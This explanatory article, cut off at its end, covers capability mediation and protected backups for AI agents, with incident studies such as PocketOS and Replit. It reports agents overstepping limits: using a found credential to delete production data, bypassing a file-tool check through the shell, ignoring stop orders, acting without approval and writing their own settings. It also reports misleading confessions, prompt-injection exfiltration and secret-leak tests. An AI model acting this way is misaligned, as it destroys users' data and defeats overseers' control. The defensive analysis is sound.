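# Limiting what AI agents can do and keeping recovery out of their reach

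## What is an agent harness, and when does it hold operational authority?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and chooses what to do next, often for many rounds without human input. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the agent harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness assembles what the model reads, runs the tools, holds the passwords and access keys, and stores whatever must carry over between steps or sessions.

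A harness whose tools only look things up on public websites can do little damage. Many harnesses now reach databases, cloud accounts, deployment systems and payments, where two defences matter. In capability mediation, a trusted component called the mediator sits between the agent and the live system and allows only actions that a narrow permission covers. Protected recovery keeps backups, and the means of restoring from them, where the agent cannot delete or alter them. Much of the thinking behind both comes from operating-system security of the 1970s and 1980s.

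Definitions of the harness differ more in wording than in substance. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, separates it from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent). The harness mediates between the model's output and what happens outside the model. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) defines it formally as H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ). A stands for the acting components, T for the tools and R for the resources they touch. Π is the permission policy, which specifies which agents may use which tools and resources. Φ governs what information agents may share, and Σ covers delegation, confirmation and the checking of results. A harness whose Π permits everything still meets this definition.

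### From a request to a changed system

Suppose a developer types "Delete the test customers from the staging database" (staging is the copy where a team tests changes before they go live). The harness adds this message to the model's input, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a structured request, for example a call to a database tool with a delete statement as its argument.

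At this point nothing has changed, because other code has to run the operation. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". For tools such as a command shell or a text editor, that code is in the developer's own application, while Anthropic runs the code for others, such as web search, on its servers.

The harness now reads the request and applies any policy it has. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists the choices harness designers face here: what permissions each tool receives, where execution happens, and when a risky action needs a person's approval. If the policy allows the call, the harness opens a connection with a stored credential and sends the statement. The database checks the credential, but it has no access to the conversation, so it cannot check whether a person wanted this deletion or the model misread the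 person's instructions. It deletes the rows if the credential is an administrator's and returns an error if the credential is read-only. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, and the next round begins.

The model wrote the same text in both cases. It proposes, and the harness's credential gives the proposal its force.

Operational authority is the power to change live systems, such as databases, deployments, accounts or payments, through the harness's tools and credentials. It depends on the installation, so the same model can have none in one setup and a great deal in another. A plain chat assistant has none, because a person has to carry out any advice it gives. A coding agent in a disposable container (an isolated workspace with its own files and processes, which the operator deletes after the run) can destroy everything in the container, but the operator only has to rebuild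 it. An agent with production credentials can change systems that customers are using.

Whether an agent in a container has operational authority depends on what it can reach from inside. If it finds a production key there, it has production authority. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three coding agents in containers: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Under all three, a shell command could reach an internal host, although the built-in web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address first. One process could also read another's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. When asked five times to read out such a secret, Codex CLI revealed it every time and Claude Code four times. Gemini CLI always masked it, which the paper attributes to the model's behaviour because the harness did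 nothing to hide the secret.

### The comparison with an operating system

An operating system shares a machine among programs and controls what each may access. Li and colleagues argue that a harness now does the same job, and they give three criteria: it shares the host's processes, files and network connections among several activities, makes programs reach them through a fixed interface (the tool call), and keeps state after the session ends. A chatbot meets none of these, a tool user without memory meets only the second, and a modern coding agent meets all three. "Ring 0" in the paper's title is the processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. By default, the researchers say, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent, even if a web page or a downloaded extension prompted it.

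The researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and research papers. Only 11 carried over essentially intact. Another 26 exist in a weakened form, where protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. Another 14 work so differently that the old reasoning no longer holds, and the researchers found no counterpart for the remaining 65. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as resource quotas, all-or-nothing transactions and an audit log that the audited program cannot rewrite.

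These counts are less certain than they appear. The researchers assigned 84 of the verdicts by their own analysis, and "missing" means only that they found nothing. Their thirteen experiments covered 25 mechanisms and ran unattended on a single model. Sixteen results matched the analysis, 7 made it more precise and 2 changed a verdict from missing to weakened. The researchers calculate that if the untested verdicts were wrong at the same rate, at least half of the 116 would still be missing. But they chose which mechanisms to test, so that rate may not apply to the rest. The general finding, that the functions are present but most of the protections are missing, would still hold if many verdicts were corrected.

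### What the older principles ask for

Ambient authority is permission that a process has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, regardless of its task. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) write in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that coding agents routinely start with ambient authority, inheriting access to files, credentials and the network once installed. A developer who is logged in to the company's cloud account and asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake may also give it the power to delete the company's storage.

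Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out the principles that such an arrangement breaks. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, apply this to a browser agent whose user wants it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or the rest of the user's browser session. If the user then asks it to summarise the issue, it needs a different set of permissions.

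Complete mediation is harder to achieve. Saltzer and Schroeder require a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery. One unguarded route is enough to defeat it. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but that check doesn't cover the shell. In all five of Li and colleagues' runs with a real model, the model wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model may have done this without malice.

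Separation of privilege means that an action requires two keys, held separately. If a deletion requires both the agent's request and someone else's approval, no single accident or deception can cause it. This protection is lost if the approval is a token in a file the agent can read, because the agent can then supply both the request and the approval.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise denying access by default and granting permission as the exception, because mistakes are then more likely to be noticed. Somebody complains when a list of permitted actions leaves out a legitimate one, but an action missing from a list of forbidden ones may go through unnoticed.

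### The confused deputy and the capability

A program can have a good reason for each of its permissions and still use the wrong one. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

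The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from both the user and the licence, and could not specify which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

His answer was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket". It both names a resource and grants permission to perform certain operations on it. (The term here doesn't refer to a model's skill.) The compiler holds one capability for its statistics file, and the user gives it another for the output. A user without a capability for the billing file can't give the compiler one, even if they know the file's name. Access lists instead record who may use each resource. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved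 in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

Suppose a support agent's job is to summarise a customer's complaint and save the summary in that customer's folder. The harness has one storage key for all the company's folders. A document attached to the complaint contains an instruction to save the document's text over the price list. If the model complies, the key permits the write and the price list is lost, much as the billing records were at Tymshare. If the mediator had issued a capability for writing only to the customer's folder, the request would have failed, although the agent could still have filled that folder with nonsense.

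A language model is in one respect a worse deputy than the compiler was. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it "inherently confusable" because it does not distinguish instructions from data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC article's author, who advises reducing the risk and impact instead of hoping for a fix.

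### Why a limit covers cases that an instruction may miss

The support agent failed because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In a benchmark that Liu cites, these attacks worked on an agent running on GPT-4 in 24% of 1,054 test cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure can't be applied to current models, but it shows that the failure can happen under ordinary conditions.

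Agents also make honest mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with the length of the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps has no errors with probability pⁿ. Liu calculates that at 99% per step, this probability is about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so the formula underestimates how often they finish a task correctly. However, an agent may notice a deletion too late to undo it.

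Models can also exceed their instructions with no attacker involved. Liu describes agents that were supposed to produce a plan and wait for approval, but carried out the plan without approval. In another case, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after explicit orders to stop. These are practitioners' reports, and they don't show how often this happens.

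A limit on authority works the same way whether a model is confused, hijacked or overeager, because the mediator compares each request with a grant, whatever the reason for the request. A credential that cannot delete mail will not delete it in any of these cases. The written rule "never delete anything without asking", by contrast, depends on the model's reading and judgement. A mistaken model may respect the rule and still delete live data, believing that it has permission to clear a test folder. Under prompt injection, the rule arrives in the same input as the attacker's text, which may override it. When an overeager model exceeds its instructions, it has already read the rule and the rule did not stop it.

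Li and colleagues use a 1972 test from the security researcher James Anderson, which requires a mechanism that guards access to be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering by whatever it governs, and simple enough to verify. Rules in a prompt fail all three requirements. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly distinguishes persistent instructions, which shape behaviour "without guaranteeing compliance", from sandboxing, which enforces restrictions. Christodorescu and colleagues object that if a second model acts as the guard and decides correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1% it gets wrong.

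Instructions and good training are still useful. Li and colleagues found that in all 99 valid runs, the model preserved an edit that someone else had made to a file in the meantime, even where the harness had no check against overwriting it. Such behaviour probably prevents most accidents, but it isn't guaranteed in the next model or in an unfamiliar situation. When a harness holds operational authority, one exception can be enough to cause serious harm.

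The limit also has to be out of the agent's reach. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets a design rule that logic the agent controls must not be able to rewrite policy or authority on its own. Current products can fall short of this rule. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents with approval prompts switched off, and all three could write to their own settings files, although the researchers did not check whether the programs then adopted the changes.

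### What prevention leaves to recovery

Even a perfect mediator stops only actions outside the grant. An agent whose job is to remove duplicate customer records needs permission to delete customer records, and it can delete the wrong ones. Narrowing the grant reduces what the agent can destroy, but narrowing it too far makes the task impossible. Recovery has to deal with the harm that remains, and with harm that occurs because someone made the grant too broad or the mediator missed an action it should have blocked.

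Recovery begins with a restore point, which is a saved earlier state, such as a backup, snapshot or checkpoint. Returning the system to that state is called a rollback. A rollback can't undo effects outside the system, such as a sent email or a completed payment. Operators can at most offset these with a new action, such as a refund, which is called compensation. Li and colleagues place this problem among the most urgent gaps in their map. They describe tasks that mix reversible and irreversible steps, where the agent has no transaction that binds the steps together and no point to roll back to.

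Whether a restore point helps after an agent's mistake depends on its failure domain, the set of things that one mistake or one compromised credential can damage together. Suppose a company keeps its database and its nightly snapshots in the same cloud account, and the agent's key can delete both. The snapshots will help if a disk breaks, but they don't protect against the agent because they share a failure domain with the data. A copy in a second account, under a credential that the harness never holds, is in a different failure domain. Destroying the data for good then takes two separate credentials, which is the rule of two keys again. The software company PocketOS had no such separation when an agent deleted its live data together with the backups.

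## What happened when agents could delete both live data and its backups?

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its production data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that data and the recent backups with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

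### From a staging task to an empty volume

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Crane writes that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but that it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which stores a database's files.

The agent needed a Railway token to do this, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it.

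The agent then sent a request to Railway's API (the interface programs use to send the company commands) to delete a volume that held production data. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how a production volume's identifier ended up in a staging task. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

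The backups were also deleted, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest backup he could recover was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

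### Where the accounts agree and where they don't

Railway published its own account within days. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API had no way to undo the deletion. These points are about the best supported in the case, since Railway had good reason to deny the last one. The details about the staging task and the credential mismatch rely on Crane's account.

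Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway customers can limit what a token can do. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that customers can limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

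Narrower tokens did exist, and one limited to staging could not have affected production. But PocketOS wanted this token for managing domains, which probably belonged to its production services, and a token limited to production might well have allowed the same volume to be deleted. Abdelwahab describes no token that can only change domains. The only finer permissions he mentions are for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. Crane therefore seems right that tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations, but wrong that they couldn't be limited to particular environments.

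They also differ over what happened to the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the customer's backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but that Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite and the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Both parties confirm a recovery, but only Railway says it was complete. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy the data came from. If it was the offsite one, PocketOS recovered its data from a backup that its token could not reach and that Crane, thirty hours after the deletion, did not know he could count on.

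News reports introduced further errors. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", but Crane's post mentions no such command. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment, which Crane's account contradicts. Jacobs also treats three months of data as permanently lost, but the data was later recovered.

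### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's role for a later post. He argues that PocketOS followed vendors' recommendations by using a flagship model with explicit safety rules in a popular tool. He also writes that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

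Abdelwahab assigns more of the responsibility to the agent. He writes that it "skipped past" Railway's protections by going to a legacy endpoint, an older route into the API. That wording understates Railway's responsibility, because the agent sent an ordinary request to a working API and did not break through any protection. The dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, and an earlier post by Abdelwahab describes the delay as the default in Railway's deletion workflow, but the API did not delay them. The API checked the token, which carried permission to delete volumes. Managing domains does not require that permission, so granting it broke Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, and the API had no delay or confirmation to make up for it.

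PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane nearly concedes the second point when he tells other customers that Railway's volume backups shouldn't be their only copy.

Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other, so a faulty deployment script with the same token would have destroyed the same data. That weakness predated the agent, but the agent looked for a credential nobody had given it and used it for something nobody had requested. Railway could fix the weakness quickly, and with more certainty than anyone can fix a model's judgement. Abdelwahab reports that API deletions now wait 48 hours and that the company has also delayed the deletion of backups.

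Railway also recommends its server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Users choose which projects the agent can access, and no long-lived token is stored on disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, or bypass the server with an old token left in a file, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

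### Deletions with other causes

In the PocketOS case the agent used a credential its task did not require, whereas Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, gave his agent the power to destroy his systems as part of the job. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how he was adding a second website to the same Amazon cloud setup with Terraform, a program that creates and removes infrastructure from a written description. Claude had advised him to keep the sites separate. Grigorev forgot to supply the state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, so the first run created duplicates. He then uploaded the file, expecting Claude to finish removing the duplicates. Instead, Claude followed the file and ordered Terraform to destroy everything listed there, including both sites, a database with two and a half years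 of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups.

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an AI agent had erased the data in a live database. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands and repair the schema, the definition of the tables. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to plan a change. Prisma's planning step replays earlier changes in a scratch copy called a "shadow" database, and the agent mistakenly gave the live database's address for it. Prisma's article *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because that database is meant to be disposable. All 22 tables lost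 their contents, and two disappeared altogether because the old change files did not mention them.

Madden calls such cases tool failures in an article promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. The design flaw is real, and the Prisma documentation had only warned against it. But he also admits that no tool can stop a process with production keys from opening its own connection and running any command. A similar mix-up happened with another company's model the same month. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the engineer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted his production data while cleaning up after a test run, because the test address in his code pointed to the live database.

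In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, according to Briefly's *Local Tech Company's AI Agent 'Panics,' Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates Cover-Up*.

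A television case from October 2026 may not belong here, because the data loss is certain but its cause is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a story from the newspaper Aftonbladet about *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality series. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied the claim about an agent outright. Priestley (2026), *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports the denial.

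| Case | Credential held | Destructive operation | Missing check | Location of restore points | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | One API request to delete a volume | No delay or confirmation in the API; no token limited to domains | Same volume; Railway also reports offsite copies | All data, according to Railway; Crane confirms a recovery |
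| Grigorev's websites | Power to create and destroy his cloud setup | Terraform command to destroy everything in the state file | No deletion protection; no human review of the final plan | Snapshots within reach of the same command | The data, in about a day, with Amazon's help |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Direct access to the live database | Planning step that empties its scratch database | No test of whether the address was disposable; no approval step | Backups existed; location unreported | Most content, partly from backups and partly by rebuilding |
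| Replit, July 2025 | Access to the live database; exact rights unreported | Deletion during a code freeze | Nothing enforced the freeze; development and production not separate | Unreported | The database, according to Briefly |
| Swedish television edit, October 2026 (agent's role denied) | Server access, according to unnamed sources | Loss of the finished edit | Unknown | A backup system that failed, according to TV4 | Raw footage survives; the edit does not |

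In the first two cases, one operation destroyed both the live data and the copies its owner relied on, and the owner then needed the provider's help. The other three cases do not show this, and their reports omit the location of the backups, the detail an operator would most need to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

### An agent's confession as evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution with details that come from the chatbot itself.

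That caution is justified because a model writes such a reply as it writes any other text, from what is in its context. Here that would have included its rules, the record of its actions and a question from a user who had just lost his data. A model could use this material to write a convincing admission of carelessness, whatever had caused the request. Even if the agent never opened the documentation, reading it might not have changed the outcome.

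The agent also confessed to breaking a rule that did not cover what it had done. The only rule on destructive actions that it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent's request to Railway was not a git command. Crane took the confession as proof that the safeguard had failed, but the more useful lesson is that whoever wrote the rule had not thought of storage volumes.

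Replit's agent called the deletion irreversible, according to Briefly, but Replit later restored the database. Nobody can check the agent's statement that it had "panicked" at empty query results. An investigator would learn more from the log of tool calls and what the model wrote before the deletion, and most from rerunning the same situation many times with one condition changed.

An agent's quick report of damage is more useful than its explanation of the cause. Antipov describes Claude Opus 5 stopping its work to tell the developer that the database was gone and that the model was to blame. The report of the loss was correct and gave the developer a chance to react, but the explanation left out the person who had granted the access and the tool that emptied a database without requiring confirmation.

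### Why these reports give no failure rate

The failure rate is the number of deletions divided by the number of sessions in which an agent could have caused one. Nobody has published the number of such sessions for these products. Ten deletions would be alarming in ten thousand sessions but much less so in a hundred million.

The first number is also unreliable, because a founder with angry customers posts on X, while a company that restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Popular stories also get counted more than once. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) groups three reports of the Claude Opus 5 deletion that all go back to one Reddit user. One of them dates the event to early August, although Antipov had covered it on 30 July. A careless count would also include the Swedish series. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-5.6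 deleted users' files without authorisation and described this as rare, without giving a figure.

The PocketOS case alone is enough to show that a token created for domain names could delete a production database. The token would be unsafe no matter how many sessions passed without incident. There is also little sign that operators can just wait for better models to solve the problem. About three months later, Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used, reportedly emptied a live database.

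## How does capability mediation work, from proposed action to effect?

PocketOS's token let anyone who presented it perform any operation on the account. Under capability mediation, the agent could still have proposed deleting the production volume, but the proposal would have had no effect unless the agent's grant covered the deletion.

### Issuing the grant

The grant must come from a source that the agent cannot influence. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mediator for workflows in which one agent hands subtasks to others. A trusted adapter outside the model turns the user's task into the first grant, called the root grant. The prototype uses templates to do this, and for real use the paper proposes adding company policy and asking the user to confirm new outside destinations. If the model wrote the root grant, a hidden instruction in a document could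 shape the permissions as well as the request.

In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the agent itself requests a capability. It specifies its intent, the stored secret it needs and the limits of the request, and a policy engine grants the request, denies it or requires further approval. The stated intent may not be true, so the system is no safer than its policy, and someone still has to decide what that policy should allow.

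A complete grant answers seven questions. The table answers them for the earlier example of deleting test customers from a staging database.

| Part of the grant | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may use it | This cleanup agent, in this session |
| Resource | What it applies to | The customer table in staging |
| Operation | What the holder may do | Delete rows, but not the table |
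| Argument limits | Which requests are acceptable | Only rows marked as test data, at most 500 |
| Purpose | Which task it serves | Removing test customers |
| Expiry | When it stops working | After 30 minutes or three calls |
| Right to delegate | Whether the holder may pass it on | No |

A grant made of separate lists can permit more than its author intended. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that independent lists authorise every combination of their entries. Suppose an agent needs to read the production database and delete from staging. A grant that lists "read, delete" as operations and "production, staging" as resources also lets the agent delete from production. A separate grant for each intended pair avoids the problem.

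### Testing a proposed action

DelegateGuard controls the movement of data, so its grants describe the resource in two ways. Labels record what kind of data an action moves, and a sink is the place the data goes, such as an email address or a database. The mediator permits action a under capability c only if six conditions all hold:

permit(a, c) ⇔ holder(c) = hₐ ∧ pₐ ≤ purpose(c) ∧ oₐ ∈ operations(c) ∧ Lₐ ⊆ labels(c) ∧ sₐ ∈ sinks(c) ∧ activeLineage(c)

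Here hₐ is the agent proposing the action, pₐ the action's purpose, oₐ the operation, Lₐ the set of labels on the data, and sₐ the sink. The sign ≤ means the action's purpose is the same as the grant's or part of it. The last condition holds if nobody has revoked the capability or any grant it descends from.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The worker's capability lets it transform confidential contract text and transmit it to only one sink, the reply to the user. But the contract contains a planted instruction to send its restrictive clauses to an outside web address. The table compares the legitimate call with the one the attacker wants.

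| Condition | Send the summary to the user | Send the clauses to the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Holder is the worker | Pass | Pass |
| Purpose falls within formatting the summary | Pass | Pass, if the worker claims this purpose |
| Operation is transform or transmit | Pass | Pass |
| Data carries only the contract label | Pass | Pass |
| Sink is the reply to the user | Pass | **Fail** |
| No grant in the chain is revoked | Pass | Pass |
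| Decision | Allowed | Refused |

The mediator refuses an action if any condition fails, but some conditions are stronger than others. A hijacked worker can claim any purpose within its grant, so the purpose condition adds little unless the others hold. Labels protect data only if the software that fetched the data attaches them and the worker cannot remove them. Tran-Truong and colleagues require this in their design, but they also tested attacks in which the worker was responsible for declaring the labels and omitted them. The sink condition is stronger because the mediator controls where the data goes.

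None of the six conditions examines content, so a worker that may post comments on a public code repository can put a secret in one. The researchers prove that any test that ignores content has this limit, because it must return the same result for a harmless comment and one containing a secret when the two calls are otherwise identical. Sinks such as public comments therefore need a further check on what the agent is about to publish.

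The test also enforces whatever grants it is given, including bad ones. When the researchers added one outside web address to the root grants for convenience, 30 of their 45 attacks succeeded, although the mediator had not changed.

### Narrowing, expiry and revocation

An agent that delegates work must also delegate some authority. In DelegateGuard, the mediator creates the new grant, and only if it stays within the old one:

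purpose(child) ≤ purpose(parent), labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent), operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent), sinks(child) ⊆ sinks(parent), depth(child) < depth(parent)

Depth is the number of further delegations allowed, so an agent whose depth is zero cannot delegate. Since no delegation can add permissions, the last agent in a chain has none that the root grant lacked. In the contract example, the first agent could also read documents and write to an internal sink, but it passed neither permission to the worker. If the first agent tried to give the worker access to the outside web address, the mediator would refuse to create the grant.

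Narrowing every grant does not limit what several agents can do together. One worker might read sensitive files while another publishes to the web, each within its own grant. Zhu and Wang therefore evaluate all active grants under the same controller together. Their rules can forbid one party from holding both permissions, or allow only one active worker at a time. Issuing a new grant doesn't reset the count.

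Some agents can also extend themselves by writing new tools, loading packaged instructions or starting child processes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime in which none of these steps adds authority over existing resources. The list of tools shown to a model influences which actions it proposes, but the runtime uses a separate set of capabilities to decide which actions to allow. If an agent writes a tool that deletes files, its code must still call the runtime's file operation, which checks the agent's capability. A person's approval cannot replace a missing capability, because the runtime requires both.

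Revoking a grant must also revoke every grant derived from it. Many harnesses put delegated work in a queue, so a worker may start after the user has cancelled the task. A plain list of permitted destinations would let the worker continue, because its destination is still on the list. DelegateGuard marks the cancelled grant and all its descendants as revoked, so the sixth condition fails. In five such cases, the plain list permitted every late action and DelegateGuard refused them all.

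Expiry ends grants that nobody remembers to revoke, so a token forgotten in a file eventually becomes harmless. Grants in DelegateGuard's prototype don't expire, though its designers say deployments can add an expiry date. CapSeal gives each capability a time limit and a maximum number of calls, and Agent libOS can issue single-use capabilities.

The mediator records each decision as it makes it. DelegateGuard's log includes the reason for a refusal, such as a wrong holder or an unlisted sink, which helps an operator tell an attack from a grant that was too narrow for the job. Zhang adds the rule that a log entry never counts as permission, so a record that someone approved a deletion yesterday does not authorise another one today.

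### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A narrow grant achieves little if the agent also holds the password to the live system, because the agent can then bypass the mediator. In CapSeal, the agent holds only a handle, which is a reference to a capability. The mediator, which Jin and colleagues call the broker, holds the secret and performs the operation.

Suppose an agent needs to call a language-model service over HTTP. It registers a session, requests a capability and receives a handle. It then submits the handle with the content of its request. The broker checks that the session is active, that the handle has not expired or been revoked and still has calls left, and that the policy still allows the action. A component called a typed executor then checks the request against the limits for that type of operation. The broker adds the secret key and sends the request only after these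 checks pass. It removes credentials from the reply before returning it.

The handle works only in the session that created it. The broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system, so another process that finds the handle in a log cannot use it. Every call also carries a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so an attacker cannot repeat an old call.

The typed executor limits what the agent can do with the handle, whereas a general relay that added the key to any request would hide the key but still let the agent do most of what the key allows. CapSeal's HTTP executor fixes the method, host and path of each request, limits its size, rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies and checks the body against a declared format. The body check is essential for services that receive every command at one address, because requests to add a domain and to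 delete a volume may differ only in the body.

The executor for SSH, the protocol for running commands on remote machines, works on the same principle. It restricts the host, the user, the start of the command, the number of arguments and the amount of output. It also compares the remote machine's cryptographic key with the expected one, so a different machine with the same name fails the check. Jin and colleagues decided against SSH agent forwarding, a common arrangement that lets a program request signatures made with a private key it never sees, because the AI agent would still have had an open channel for using the key, with limits that are hard to enforce.

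Hiding a token from an agent does not narrow the permissions it has been granted. If PocketOS's agent had held a handle limited to managing domains, with no token in a file to find, the broker would have refused to delete the volume. If the handle had covered Railway's whole API, the deletion would have succeeded even though the token stayed secret.

Jin and colleagues measured how much time the broker adds. They compared the broker with direct calls and with their own simplified reconstructions of two other defences, CaMeL and ClawKeeper, using 500 trials for each system and protocol.

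| Median time in milliseconds | Direct | CapSeal | CaMeL-style | ClawKeeper-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.392 | 0.896 |
| SSH | 7.470 | 7.678 | 7.795 | 8.421 |

CapSeal adds 0.149 ms to a typical HTTP call and 0.208 ms to a typical SSH command, but its 95th percentile for SSH commands, 10.5 ms, was the highest of the four. The measurements used local targets and left out model calls and the initial SSH key exchange. They also don't include the time a person takes to approve a request, which would usually be much longer than any of these figures. The results suggest that the checks are too fast for delay to be a reason to skip them.

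The security results support only part of CapSeal's design. When the researchers used scripted prompts to try to extract an HTTP key, both comparison systems that gave the agent direct access revealed it every time, and CapSeal never did. No system leaked an SSH key, so that test could not show an advantage for CapSeal. In the test of unauthorised use, agents tried to use a credential on a forbidden host, path or command. This test could not show an advantage either, because every attempt failed under every system, including those without a broker. The experiments therefore show that CapSeal can keep an HTTP key out of the agent's output, but not that its limits stop misuse that would otherwise have happened. The researchers did not test SSH on real remote hosts.

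### Authority gained during a task

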